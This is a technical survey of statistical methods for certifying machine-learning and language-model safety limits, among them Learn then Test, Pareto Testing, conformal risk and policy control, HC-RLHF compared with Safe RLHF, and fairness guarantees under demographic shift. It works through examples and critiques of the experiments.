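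Fixed sequence testing can sometimes replace the Bonferroni correction. The user orders the settings beforehand, starting with those most likely to be safe. The program tests each at the full δ and stops at the first one that doesn't pass. It can certify a bad setting only if the first bad one in the order passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. The list can therefore be as long as the user likes without requiring more data, but the order must not depend on the test data.

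The employer can use this to improve on the large penalty weight. The program trains a line on 4,000 applicants so that the sample gap is zero, then lists lines with slopes that decrease in steps of 0.001. It tests them in that order on the other 6,000 applicants and keeps the last one that passes. As before, the first line passes for 77% of data sets. But the employer now gets a slope of about 0.975 on average, and a mean squared error of about 0.95 instead of 1.00. The returned line breaks the limit for about 1% of data sets.

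When several settings must be adjusted at once, there may be no obvious order in which to test them, so Angelopoulos and colleagues use a graph in which each certified setting's share of δ is passed to its neighbours. They tested this on a classifier of small photographs that had to flag unfamiliar kinds of image. It was allowed to wrongly flag at most 5% of familiar images. For images it didn't flag, it returned a set of labels, which was allowed to omit the right one at most 1% of the time. Two thresholds with 1,001 values each gave about a million combinations. Across 1,000 random divisions of the data, with 8,000 images for calibration, the procedure broke the limits 10% of the time, equal to the specified δ of 0.1. The chosen thresholds also flagged more than 99% of images from ImageNet, a different collection.

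To limit two risks at once, the program uses the larger of the two p-values. It does not need to divide δ between the risks, and neither does the Seldonian safety test of a single candidate. Angelopoulos and colleagues also tried a bound that holds for every setting simultaneously, similar in principle to the uniform bounds of constrained learning theory, but found its practical performance "quite poor".

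### Testing along a Pareto frontier

A user with several objectives usually wants a setting that is safe and also does well on the other objectives. In *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing*, Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2022) wanted to limit a language model's loss of accuracy while minimising the compute needed to run it. Their method uses one part of the held-out data to find the Pareto frontier across all the objectives. It discards every other setting and orders those on the frontier by how likely each seems to meet the limits. It then runs a fixed sequence test along the frontier on the second part of the data, and picks the setting that passes with the least compute.

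As with candidate selection, a poor search on the first part can leave the user with few certified settings, but it can't weaken the guarantee. Users can also switch randomly between certified settings, because the average of several losses below a limit is below that limit.

The experiments used BERT, a 12-layer language model, on five text classification tasks. The program could save computation by dropping parts of the input, stopping at an early layer, or removing some attention heads (the units that relate words to each other). Combining the thresholds for these gave 6,480 settings. With δ = 0.1, a Bonferroni correction would raise the number of failure-free cases needed for a 5% limit from 45 to 216.

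Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues compared Pareto Testing with two other valid procedures at several limits on accuracy loss, from 2.5 to 20 percentage points. Pareto Testing found the settings that needed the least computation on every task and at every limit. One of the other procedures ordered settings only by how safe they seemed, so its ordering could not favour whichever of two equally accurate settings needed less computation.

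They also tried two methods without a valid correction. One picked the cheapest setting that satisfied the limit on the sample, and the other required each setting to pass a test at level δ without adjusting for the number of settings. In 100 random splits of the data for one task, both exceeded the limit more often than the permitted 10%. The second method used a proper statistical test, so its failures came from testing many settings without a correction.

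The first stage can use a standard optimiser instead of trying all 6,480 settings. With 50 evaluations, this gave reasonable results, though the full grid did better at some limits. *Uncertainty Quantification and Risk Control for Multiple Sound Source Localization* (2026) has since applied Pareto Testing to systems that locate several sound sources.

### Stopping early and using fewer labels

The tests so far fix the number of cases in advance. Suppose a tester checks 59 cases against a limit of 5%, sees one failure, and continues to 93 because a 93-case test permits one failure. A model that fails in just over 5% of cases then has two chances to pass, which raises its overall chance of passing from 5% to about 7.5%.

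Farzaneh and Simeone describe adaptive versions of Learn then Test that avoid this problem with e-processes, which are measures of evidence that stay valid whenever the tester stops. An e-process works like the capital of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets that the model is safe, at odds that would be fair if its violation rate were exactly 5%. If the rate is 5% or higher, the capital doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. A tester can therefore certify the model as soon as the capital reaches 20, however often they have checked.

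For example, a bet designed for a model with a 1% violation rate multiplies the capital by 0.99/0.95 after each success and by 0.01/0.05 after each failure. The capital reaches 20 after 73 successes in a row, or after 113 cases if one of them fails. The fixed-size tests needed 59 and 93 cases, so being able to stop at any time takes about a fifth more data here. In return, testers can stop early on promising settings and use their labels where they learn most.

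Farzaneh and Simeone cover two further improvements. The first is a version of Pareto Testing that uses a graph of how reliable different settings are, and it has been tried on prompts for language models. The second uses an automatic judge to label most of the cases and a smaller number of real labels to correct the judge's bias, which helps when people would otherwise have to label thousands of responses.

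### Bounds on the expected loss

Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos and colleagues proposed in 2022, instead limits the expected loss on the next case, averaged over both the calibration data and the case itself. As with the two tumour algorithms at the start of this comparison, this average can be low even when there is a small chance of a very bad model.

The method applies when a single setting makes the model more cautious and the loss never increases with caution. The program takes the least cautious setting for which

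(L₁ + … + Lₙ + B)/(n + 1) ≤ ε,

where L₁ to Lₙ are the calibration losses and B is the largest possible loss. The extra B stands in for the unknown next case. If each case either fails or doesn't, 19 calibration cases are enough for a limit of 5%, because one imaginary failure in 20 cases is exactly 5%.

A test with 95% confidence needs 59 cases for the same limit because it gives a stronger guarantee. Under the weaker guarantee with 19 cases, the chosen setting fails more than 5% of the time for up to 38% of calibration sets. With 999 cases this share rises to nearly half, but the failure rate then usually exceeds 5% by less than a percentage point. The employer's line on the edge of the sample constraint behaved similarly.

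A user could convert the expected guarantee into a high-probability one with Markov's inequality, but this would be wasteful. To be 95% sure that the violation rate is below 5%, the user would have to limit the expected rate to 0.25%, which takes 399 cases without a failure. Someone who only cares about the total number of failures over many separate deployments doesn't need δ and can use the expected bound to deploy a less cautious model.

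Some losses can rise as a system becomes more cautious. Suppose a program removes medical claims below a confidence threshold, and the loss is the share of remaining claims that are false. An answer contains a false claim with confidence 0.9 and two true ones with confidence 0.8 and 0.7. Keeping all three gives a loss of one third. Raising the threshold to 0.75 removes a true claim and increases the loss to one half. Raising it to 0.85 leaves only the false claim, so the loss is one.

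For losses that can rise as the setting becomes more cautious, *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) relies on stability instead, meaning that the chosen setting must not depend too much on any single calibration case. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) bounds how far the expected loss can exceed the limit. Learn then Test does not need the loss to fall with caution, because it tests each setting separately.

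### Conformal Policy Control

Prinster and colleagues apply the expected bound to a policy that has to try new behaviour. The user has a safe policy θ₀, whose expected loss is known to be within the limit ε, and a new policy θ₁ that promises better results but may be unsafe. Conformal Policy Control creates a compromise between them:

θ_β(u|x) ∝ min(θ₁(u|x), β θ₀(u|x)),

where u is an action and x the situation. The formula caps the new policy's probability for each action at β times the safe policy's, then rescales the results to sum to 1. A very low β gives back the safe policy and a very high β the new one.

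Suppose there are three actions, and action C causes harm half the time while A and B never do.

| Policy | A | B | C | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe policy | 80% | 15% | 5% | 2.5% |
| Compromise with β = 1 | 33% | 50% | 17% | 8.3% |
| Compromise with β = 2 | 20% | 60% | 20% | 10% |
| New policy | 10% | 30% | 60% | 30% |

The program chooses β using only data from the safe policy. It weights each past case by how often the compromise would take that action relative to the safe policy, and adds one imaginary case with the largest possible weight and loss. Suppose the records contain 160 uses of A, 30 of B and 10 of C, five of them harmful. At β = 1 the weighted estimate is 9.8%, and at β = 2 it is 11.8%. The program searches upwards from the smallest β and stops before the estimate exceeds the limit, so with a limit of 10% it allows β = 1 but not β = 2.

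To use the compromise, the program can draw actions from the new policy and reject some of them, a procedure called rejection sampling. At β = 2 it keeps every A and B but only one C in six, so it rejects half of all draws. Rejection sampling also works for a language model, which has too many possible responses to list them all and rescale their probabilities. It requires extra computation each time the model runs.

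### What the theorem requires

Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected loss is at most

ε + max(ε, B − ε) s,

where s is the average relative change in β when one calibration case is replaced by another. If ε = 0.1, B = 1 and s = 0.05, the bound is 0.145. The theorem assumes that the safe policy really is within the limit, that losses lie between 0 and B, that every policy gives some probability to the same actions, and that a suitable β always exists. The environment must also stay the same, so that only the policy changes.

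The theorem holds regardless of how the new policy was trained. It also covers several rounds, in which earlier compromises produce the data for later ones. With several rounds, however, the exact weights depend on every possible ordering of the past data, and there are too many orderings to compute. The program used in the experiments approximates the weights by treating all past policies as one mixture, and it estimates the largest weight from a sample, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover it.

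The first experiment tested the underlying method for losses that don't fall steadily with caution, without the policy part. Prinster and colleagues used answers to medical questions from GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older language model. Another model had split the answers into separate claims, and the program removed claims below a confidence threshold to keep the average share of false claims within a limit. They tested limits between 0.5% and 10%. Over 25 random divisions of the data, the method kept the average share at or below every limit and retained at least as many true claims as Learn then Test, often many more.

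That comparison favours the expected bound by design, since Learn then Test gives up some performance to provide a high-probability guarantee, which the other method doesn't offer. GPT-3.5-Turbo also labelled the claims as true or false by comparing them with reference answers. The limits therefore apply to the claims it labelled false, and a doctor may reject different ones.

The sequence design experiment did use the full method. A small language model had to improve sequences of 32 symbols, scored by an artificial function that imitates biological molecule design. Some sequences are infeasible, like a protein that no cell could produce. Without control, the share of infeasible proposals quickly rose above 80%. Conformal Policy Control kept it near the chosen limit while the scores kept improving. With limits above 60%, the best results were slightly better than without control, probably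 because the model wasted fewer attempts. Such high limits are acceptable here because a violation only wastes one evaluation, but they would be useless for preventing serious harm.

### Certifying and regulating

Prinster and colleagues compare their method with Seldonian algorithms and write that high-probability bounds are more conservative but protect against the worst cases, while expected bounds are tighter on average but allow occasional violations. They consider the biggest difference to be that their method can regulate an unsafe model, whereas a Seldonian algorithm can only certify the solution it returns.

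This difference seems to come from the usual design of Seldonian algorithms, not their definition. The compromise policies for different values of β form a list of candidates ordered from safest to riskiest, which fixed sequence testing can certify one by one. The weighted losses from the safe policy's data have the same expected value as the compromise policy's losses, so Hoeffding's inequality applies, provided the program can compute the weights. In the example with three actions, the largest weight at β = 1 is 10/3, so the test would need about 11 times as many cases as a test on data from the compromise policy itself. This procedure would regulate an existing model and also satisfy the Seldonian requirement.

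### When a model and a test form a Seldonian algorithm

Any training method can be made into a Seldonian algorithm by testing the trained model on separate data and returning NSF if the model fails, provided the test's validity does not depend on false assumptions. Thomas and colleagues were right that a penalty or a sample constraint alone does not control δ, but adding such a test does.

The procedure has to include everything that happens before deployment. If a company retrains until a model passes, the failure rate of the whole process can be far above the δ of each test. Anyone who claims the guarantee for a model should therefore be able to say how many earlier models failed and how the tests accounted for them.

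Candidate selection cannot make the guarantee stronger, but aiming for a smaller gap than the limit makes the algorithm more likely to return a line. If the employer's program trains to a sample gap of 0.1, the line passes 11% of the time. Aiming for 0.04 raises the pass rate to 59%, and aiming for zero raises it to 77%, but each smaller target also increases the error. Testing a sequence of lines that starts from zero keeps the 77% pass rate and recovers much of the lost accuracy, so proposing an ordered list can be better than a single candidate.

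Adjusting a threshold after training can't always replace this kind of planning. The employer could choose any slope, but a classifier trained without a constraint may have no threshold that satisfies it at a useful level of accuracy. A held-out test would then correctly reject every setting, and the developer would have to train a different model.

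## High-confidence safety constraints in language-model training

Developers can also train a language model under a limit on harm and then test it on prompts not used in training. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues do this in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, with a method they call HC-RLHF. It builds on Safe RLHF, which trains under the same kind of limit but has no final test.

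### Safe RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's choices between pairs of responses. When a prompt asks for something harmful, people have to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness in a single choice. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone asking how to become a serial killer. A complete, well-organised answer is more helpful, while a refusal is more harmless.

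Crowdworkers therefore ranked each pair twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They also labelled each response as safe or unsafe, and a response counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They agreed with each other on 69% of helpfulness judgements and 67% of safety judgements, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

The helpfulness rankings train a reward model r, and the harmlessness rankings train a cost model c. For a prompt x, the cost model puts the probability that people find response y more harmful than response y′ at

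σ(c(x, y) − c(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

This is the Bradley–Terry model of comparisons. For example, if the first response's cost is 2 higher than the second's, people should pick the first as more harmful 88% of the time.

Rankings determine only differences in cost, so they can't show where harm begins. Dai and colleagues used the safety labels to set that boundary at zero. They added a term to the training loss that pushes the costs of harmful responses above zero and those of harmless responses below it.

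Ideally, every response would have a cost of at most zero. Reinforcement learning has no straightforward way to ensure this for all possible responses, so Dai and colleagues limited the average instead, using a Lagrange multiplier:

maximise E[r(x, y)] subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ ε.

Dai and colleagues applied the procedure three times to Alpaca-7B, and from the second round on, researchers wrote attack prompts to expose remaining weaknesses. On the evaluation prompts, crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses harmful, compared with 2.45% of those from the final model, Beaver-v3. Human raters also found Beaver-v3 more helpful. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100, but none balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well as the adjustable multiplier.

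This is a large improvement, but the multiplier responds to average cost during training, and no step sets a limit δ on the probability that the finished model's true average cost exceeds ε.

### A stricter target in training

HC-RLHF treats a set of prompts as the data D and sets g(θ) = E[c(x, y)] − ε, where the average is over new prompts and the model's responses to them. It splits the prompts into D₁ for training and D₂ for the test. In the largest experiment, the training set had 72,000 samples and the test used 4,000.

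During training, the model must meet a stricter limit than the user's:

c̄ + K(δ) s ≤ ε.

Here c̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the costs of sampled responses. The factor K(δ) is

K(δ) = 4 t_B/√B + 2 t_n/√n,

where B is the number of samples in one training step, n is the number of test prompts, and t_B and t_n are the 1 − δ quantiles of Student's distribution for samples of those sizes. The second term is twice the margin that the test will add, as in the 2019 regression algorithm. The first allows for the small number of samples in each step. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues chose the multipliers 4 and 2 because they gave a good balance of safety and helpfulness in practice.

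The experiments used δ = 0.1 and four processors, each handling 32 responses per step. If B counts all 128 responses, the first term contributes 0.46 of K(δ)'s total of about 0.50. The training target is therefore an average cost half a standard deviation below the limit, while the test on 4,000 prompts adds a margin of only 0.02 standard deviations. If B counts fewer responses, the training target is stricter.

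The training program generates two responses to each prompt and scores them, then makes the one with the higher score more likely and the other less likely. This is a version of the REINFORCE algorithm called leave-one-out, because each response's score serves as the baseline for the other. The score is

r̃ − λc − λK(δ)(c² − 2c̄c)/(2s),

where r̃ is the helpfulness reward minus a charge for drifting away from the starting model. The last term comes from differentiating the standard deviation. Since c² − 2c̄c equals (c − c̄)² − c̄², it penalises a response more the further its cost is from the average.

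Suppose λ = 1, c̄ = 0, s = 4 and K(δ) = 0.5. A response with a cost of 4 loses 5 points, and one with a cost of 8 loses 12. A very safe response with a cost of −8 gains 4 points instead of 8. Lowering its cost further would gain nothing, because it would widen the spread of costs. The program estimates c̄ and s from the most recent responses and updates λ as in ordinary Lagrangian training.

### The test and the theorem

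After training, the model θc answers each prompt in D₂ and the cost model scores the answers. The program returns θc if the upper bound from Student's t-test is at most ε, and No Solution Found otherwise. The printed algorithm instead compares the bound on the raw costs with zero. This makes no difference when ε = 0, but with ε = −12 it would accept a model whose average cost is −1. This is presumably a mistake, since the theorem requires the comparison with ε.

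The theorem states that Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ, and its proof is the same as for other Seldonian algorithms. The proof assumes that the sample mean is normally distributed, so HC-RLHF is quasi-Seldonian. The proof also requires that the cost model be trained without the prompts in D₂, because the cost model is part of the definition of g.

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues reply that the central limit theorem makes normality a reasonable approximation in large samples. They also use Hoeffding's inequality in their appendix, for costs within a known range. With 4,000 prompts and δ = 0.1, its margin is 1.7% of the range's width. If a developer clips costs to between −20 and 20, the margin is 0.68, compared with 0.08 for the t-test when the clipped costs have a standard deviation of 4. The Hoeffding margin is still well below the 2 points by which training aims to undercut the limit, so requiring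 a full Seldonian guarantee on the clipped cost would rarely lead to a rejection.

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues suggest that after an NSF ("No Solution Found") result, the user may decide to go back to the base model. This could be a poor fallback for a language model. If Safe RLHF had ended in an NSF, its users would have gone back to Alpaca-7B, which had a 53% rate of harmful responses.

### Win rates against Safe RLHF

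The experiments used three small models: Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2-3B. GPT-4o-mini compared responses from models trained with HC-RLHF with those from models trained with Safe RLHF. It gave overall ratings, prioritising harmlessness, on prompts from eight categories of harm, and judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately on 100 unseen test prompts.

| Model | Judged on | HC-RLHF wins | Tie | Safe RLHF wins |
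|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | Overall, harm categories | 28% | 55% | 17% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Helpfulness | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Harmlessness | 46% | 25% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Overall, harm categories | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Helpfulness | 57% | 14% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Harmlessness | 49% | 18% | 33% |

HC-RLHF leads in every row, and the trend was similar for Qwen2-1.5B. The lead in helpfulness is clear, since two equally good models would differ this much on 100 prompts less than 1% of the time. The lead in harmlessness is less clear, since equally good models would differ as much as these did about 6% of the time for Llama and 10% for Qwen. Each comparison also involves only one trained model per method, so another training run could give a different result.

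Oddly, HC-RLHF has the stricter safety limit but its clearest lead is in helpfulness. The training algorithm may partly explain this. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues call the constraint the key distinction between the methods, but they also describe leave-one-out training as part of HC-RLHF.

Some of the gain in harmlessness probably comes from the stricter target. A fairer comparison would lower Safe RLHF's limit by the same half standard deviation. The held-out test doesn't affect the target or the win rates, because it is used only to accept or reject the finished model.

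### Thirty trials without a failure

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues checked the guarantee by running HC-RLHF 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B, with ε = 0 and δ = 0.1. Each run used 1,000 training examples resampled from the available data. None of the returned models had an average cost above the limit on a large held-out set.

No failures occurred in 30 trials. If the trials had been fully independent, this would put the failure rate below 9.5% with 95% confidence, just under the permitted 10%, but they all resampled the same data.

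More importantly, all 30 candidates passed the safety test, so the results would have been identical without it. The trials show that training reliably met the limit in this setting, but they provide no evidence that the test can reject a bad model. If a model's average cost was half a standard deviation below the limit, it would almost always pass, even with 200 test prompts.

The experimenters could easily check whether the t-test is valid for these costs. They could take a model whose average cost is just above the limit and test it, without retraining, on 1,000 different samples of prompts. If the t-test is valid, the model should pass no more than about 100 times.

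A second experiment compared the methods on Llama 3.2-3B at five limits, with one training run for each.

| Limit ε on average cost | 0 | −4 | −7 | −9 | −12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | met | met | met | broken | broken |
| HC-RLHF | met | met | met | met | met |

One would expect this pattern if Safe RLHF aims at the limit itself and HC-RLHF aims below it. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues accept that a single trial can't establish a failure rate, but argue that Safe RLHF offers no guarantee in any case, so a user can't know beforehand which limits or amounts of data will give a safe model.

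The user could check the Safe RLHF models afterwards by running the same test on them. If the normal approximation holds, the test would reject each of the two bad models with a probability of at least 90%. Safe RLHF followed by this test satisfies the same theorem as HC-RLHF, though it would probably return a model less often.

The experiments used models of up to about three billion parameters. In 2026, Entesari and Fazlyab trained models of up to nine billion under their chance constraint, but without a δ. The theorem applies to models of any size because a larger model doesn't need a larger test.

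### What a cost of zero means

Dai and colleagues used safety labels to fix the zero point of their cost model. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues left these labels out, saying that the extra terms for them artificially inflate the costs of harmful responses and deflate those of harmless ones. Their cost model therefore learns only from comparisons. Adding 5 to every cost would leave the differences unchanged and fit the rankings equally well, but it would raise a language model's average cost from −3 to 2, breaking a limit of zero.

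The limit ε = 0 therefore has no fixed meaning in HC-RLHF, although the paper counts responses with costs above zero as harmful. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) later used the same preference data and a cost model trained only on comparisons, and found that their starting model had an average cost of about zero. If this was also true in the 30 trials, the limit required only that RLHF not make the model more harmful on average than before, which is an easy target for a method that trains against harm.

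One solution is to limit the difference in average cost between the new model and the starting model. Any constant added to the costs then cancels out. The starting model also satisfies the constraint by definition, so the user can safely fall back on it if the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" (NSF). The other solution is to collect absolute judgements. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses comparisons to find directions in which a model improves, but relies on absolute judgements of harmlessness to estimate how far the model is from a limit.

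### Errors in the cost model

A cost model makes mistakes even when its zero is well placed. The cost models from the three rounds of Safe RLHF agreed with people on which of two responses was more harmful 74% to 76% of the time, and on whether a response was safe 85% to 96% of the time. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) criticises Safe RLHF's cost model for responding more to trigger words than to meaning. It trains a cost model on absolute safety labels instead, and reports about 92% agreement with human judgements.

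The held-out test does not protect against such errors, because the same cost model guides training and scores the test. Using new prompts corrects for chance in the choice of prompts, but the cost model will still misjudge the same kinds of response.

Training can increase the share of harmful responses that the cost model misses. Suppose 10 of every 100 responses are harmful and the cost model detects nine of them. If training removes those nine, one response in 91 is still harmful, but the measured rate of harm is zero. If the undetected response also scores well on helpfulness, as a complete answer to a harmful request often does, training will make responses like it more common. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues acknowledge this effect for reward models, where the score keeps rising while the responses' real quality falls.

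People, rather than the cost model, could judge the responses in the final test. If they label 500 responses and the developer wants to show with δ = 0.1 that at most 5% of responses are harmful, the model can pass with up to 18 harmful responses. A model with Beaver-v3's rate of 2.45% would pass about 96% of the time. The guarantee would cover harm as these people judge it, regardless of what the cost model had learned. This takes far less labelling than training the cost model did, but a limit of one in 10,000 would still require about 23,000 labelled responses, none of them harmful.

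*High-Confidence Policy Improvement from Human Feedback* (Tse, Thomas and Niekum, 2025) presents POSTPI, an algorithm meant to avoid making a policy worse under the true reward, which nobody observes, using only preference data. The user supplies an initial policy and a probability δ, and POSTPI keeps the chance of returning a policy worse than the initial one to at most δ. The paper demonstrates POSTPI in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated control tasks, and not on language models.

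### Averages and rare harms

HC-RLHF limits only the average cost. If costs were normally distributed, a model whose average was just far enough below zero to pass the test could still have positive costs on 49% of its responses. The trained models did much better, with costs below zero on 97% to 99% of responses, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

Rare, severe harms barely affect the average harm score. If one prompt in 10,000 gets a response with a score of 40, the average rises by 0.004, and a test on 4,000 prompts has a 67% chance of containing no such response. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, describe a related problem they call "safety compensation", in which very safe responses to some prompts can offset unsafe responses to others under an average limit. They replace the average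 limit with a constraint on every prompt and penalise each violation, which improved safety on nearly all prompts.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues constrain the whole distribution of costs with a method called RAD. They rank the costs of the new model's responses, do the same for the starting model, and compare the two costs at each rank. Ideally the new model would have the lower cost at every rank, which is called first-order stochastic dominance. The user can give the highest costs more weight, for example by counting only the worst cases, as CVaR does.

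RAD's training constraint is weaker than dominance. It requires the improvements at the ranks where the new model is better to total at least 10, without subtracting any deterioration at other ranks. If costs fell by 11 at 99% of the ranks and rose by 100 at the worst 1%, the unweighted total would be 10.89 and the model would satisfy the constraint. Chittepu and colleagues state that their guarantee of lower risk holds in full only when no rank gets worse, and report that deterioration typically approaches zero by the end of training.

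In the RAD experiments, Qwen2.5-3B was trained three times with each of seven weightings. The cost model classified 93% of Safe RLHF's responses as safe, compared with 97% for the CVaR weighting, 92% for equal weights and 88% for a weighting concentrated around a single rank. On HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training, GPT-4o-mini chose the CVaR version's response on 29% of prompts and Safe RLHF's on 25%, and rated the rest as ties. The gains over Safe RLHF are therefore small and depend on the weighting. The experiments did not include HC-RLHF, and RAD does not have a confidence parameter δ.

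To bound the rate of severe responses, a developer could set a cost threshold for severity and count how many of the 4,000 held-out test responses exceed it. If none do, the rate is below about one in 1,700 with 90% confidence. This test needs no more prompts than the t-test on the average cost and doesn't assume normality, but it still relies on the cost model to score severe responses above the threshold.

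### Safety during training

HC-RLHF checks only the finished model. That is enough if earlier versions are never deployed, but some systems learn from people during deployment. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration* aims to keep every policy within the limits with high probability, including those run only to collect feedback. Its algorithm, SafeX-RLHF, cautiously estimates the distance to each limit and makes each training step small enough not to cross it.

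*Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that two new Safe RLHF algorithms, neither of which fits a reward model, converge. It notes that earlier Safe RLHF approaches had only experimental support. The proof gives convergence rates in terms of the number of training steps and the number of questions put to people. These results concern the training procedure, so a developer who wants a confidence level for a particular trained model would still need to test that model.

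## When the data at deployment differ from the data tested

A 95% confidence level refers to repeated draws of data sets from one population, and the constraint limits an average, g(θ), over that same population. But the employer will use the line on next year's applicants, who may differ from past ones. If they do, the average that matters is a new one, g′(θ), and the proofs so far apply only to g(θ).

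### How a 2% violation rate becomes 10%

Suppose a hospital tests a network on a very large number of scans and finds that it misreads 2% of them. Nearly all the scans come from the hospital's main machine, but a few come from a portable machine, whose images the network often misreads. The hospital then buys more portable machines.

| Source of scan | Share misread | Share of scans when tested | Share of scans a year later |
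|---|---|---|---|
| Main machine | 1% | 98% | 82% |
| Portable machine | 51% | 2% | 18% |
| Overall rate of misreading | | 2% | 10% |

The network reads each kind of scan exactly as well as before. A larger test would only have measured the 2% more precisely.

The hospital could have prevented this by limiting the error rate for each machine separately. A network that misreads at most 2% of scans from each machine stays within 2% for any mix of the two. With δ = 0.05 and no failures allowed, this test takes 149 scans from each machine. But the hospital has to know in advance which groups to separate, and if it samples scans at random, it needs about 7,450 to get 149 portable ones.

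The employer's limit of |d| ≤ 0.1 already has some of this protection. Since d compares averages within groups A and B, it stays the same if group A grows from 50% to 80% of applicants. It can still change if the make-up of a group changes. Suppose that 5% of past applicants from group A paid a professional to write their résumé, which raised their score by one point without changing their aptitude, and that nobody in group B did. If q is the share of group A who pay, the gap in mean résumé scores is 2 + q, so

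d = θ₁(2 + q) − 2.

A line with slope 1 then has a d of 0.05. If the share rises to 20%, d becomes 0.2, twice the limit.

### Shifty

*Fairness Guarantees Under Demographic Shift* (Giguere, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) extends the Seldonian guarantee to such changes with a family of algorithms called Shifty. The user names an attribute that divides people into subgroups. For the employer, these could be group A applicants with a paid résumé, group A applicants without one, and group B. Shifty assumes that the subgroups' shares may change but that everything within each subgroup stays the same.

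If the user knows the new shares, the safety test can reweight the old data. To estimate the new mean error in group A, it multiplies each applicant's error by

φ = (new share of the subgroup within A) / (old share of the subgroup within A).

In the example, φ is 0.20/0.05 = 4 for applicants with a paid résumé and 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84, for the rest. The weighted average over past applicants then has the same expected value as the plain average over future applicants. The test calculates its usual upper bound from the weighted errors, without data from next year.

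Users are more likely to know a range for each share. Shifty then uses a numerical optimiser to approximate the largest upper bound over all combinations of shares within the ranges. The true shares are among these combinations, so the largest bound is at least as high as the bound for the true shares, which falls below g′(θ) with probability at most δ. So the largest bound also falls below g′(θ) with probability at most δ, and the test doesn't have to divide δ among the combinations.

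Requiring the limit to hold over a range of q narrows the choice of models and calls for a larger test. Suppose the employer wants the limit to hold for any q from 5% to 20%. The permitted slopes run from 0.927 to 1.024 at 5% and from 0.864 to 0.955 at 20%, so only slopes from 0.927 to 0.955 satisfy the limit throughout. The best of these leaves only about 0.03 on either side for sampling error. With the t-test, the employer would need to hold out about 20,000 applicants before any line could pass, compared with about 1,540 when nothing changes.

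The experiments in *Fairness Guarantees Under Demographic Shift* used US census records to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. The fairness constraints concerned race, and the shift changed the proportions of men and women. With δ = 0.05 and a known shift, Shifty's failure rate after the shift was always below 5%. Ordinary Seldonian algorithms were fair on the original population but often violated the constraints after the shift. Shifty was as accurate as the ordinary algorithms but needed slightly more data to avoid returning No Solution Found (NSF).

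For the version with ranges, the experimenters tested each model on the worst mix of people the ranges allowed. Shifty again stayed within its limit, while ordinary Seldonian algorithms often exceeded it. However, Shifty frequently returned NSF under some fairness constraints.

The experimenters ran 25 trials for each amount of data, too few to confirm a 5% failure rate, since even 25 trials without a failure are consistent with a true rate of 11%. They also created the shifts by resampling a fixed population, so Shifty's assumption held exactly. In real populations, a subgroup's makeup may change as well as its size. Giguere and colleagues warn that the guarantee may fail if this happens or if the true shares fall outside the user's ranges. Their implementation uses Student's t-test, so it is quasi-Seldonian.

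Passing a test after a shift is also a different goal from finding the fairest model. *Improving Fair Training under Correlation Shifts* (2023) reports that Shifty, when given the exact test distribution, improved fairness over a standard method. The paper's own method, which trains a new model on adjusted data, was fairer still, with similar or higher accuracy. The comparison covers average fairness, not δ, and a developer could put the retrained model through Shifty's test.

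### Known ratios and known sets of shifts

Weighted conformal prediction can handle changes that can't be described in terms of a few named subgroups. It uses the likelihood ratio v(x), the factor by which an input x is more common at deployment than in the calibration data, and assumes that the distribution of outcomes for any given input stays the same. *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (2026) notes that the standard version needs the true ratio and bounds only the expected loss over calibration sets, with no δ.

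*Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) supplies the missing δ when the ratio is known. Reweighting makes a sample less informative because a few cases carry much of the weight. Earlier bounds divided the number of calibration cases by the largest ratio. Pournaderi shows that the right divisor is roughly the average ratio over the fraction α of deployment cases with the highest ratios.

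In Pournaderi's example, a group grows from 0.05% to 1% of cases, so its ratio is about 21. With α = 5%, the group fills only a fifth of the worst 5% of cases. The average ratio there is 5.2, so a calibration set counts as about five times smaller than it is, instead of 21 times. Averaging would not help the hospital, because portable scans have a ratio of 9 and make up 18% of the new scans. They fill the whole worst 5%, so 9,000 calibration scans count as about 1,000.

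A wrong ratio weakens the guarantee. *Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026) proves that the coverage lost is at most the average of |v − v̂| over the calibration distribution, where v̂ is the ratio the user supplies. If the hospital expected portable scans to reach 10% and they reached 18%, this average would be 0.16, and the guaranteed limit would rise from 5% to 21%. Pournaderi cites a sharper result by Lei and Candès that halves the bound on the loss to 8 percentage points, the amount by which the hospital misjudged the share.

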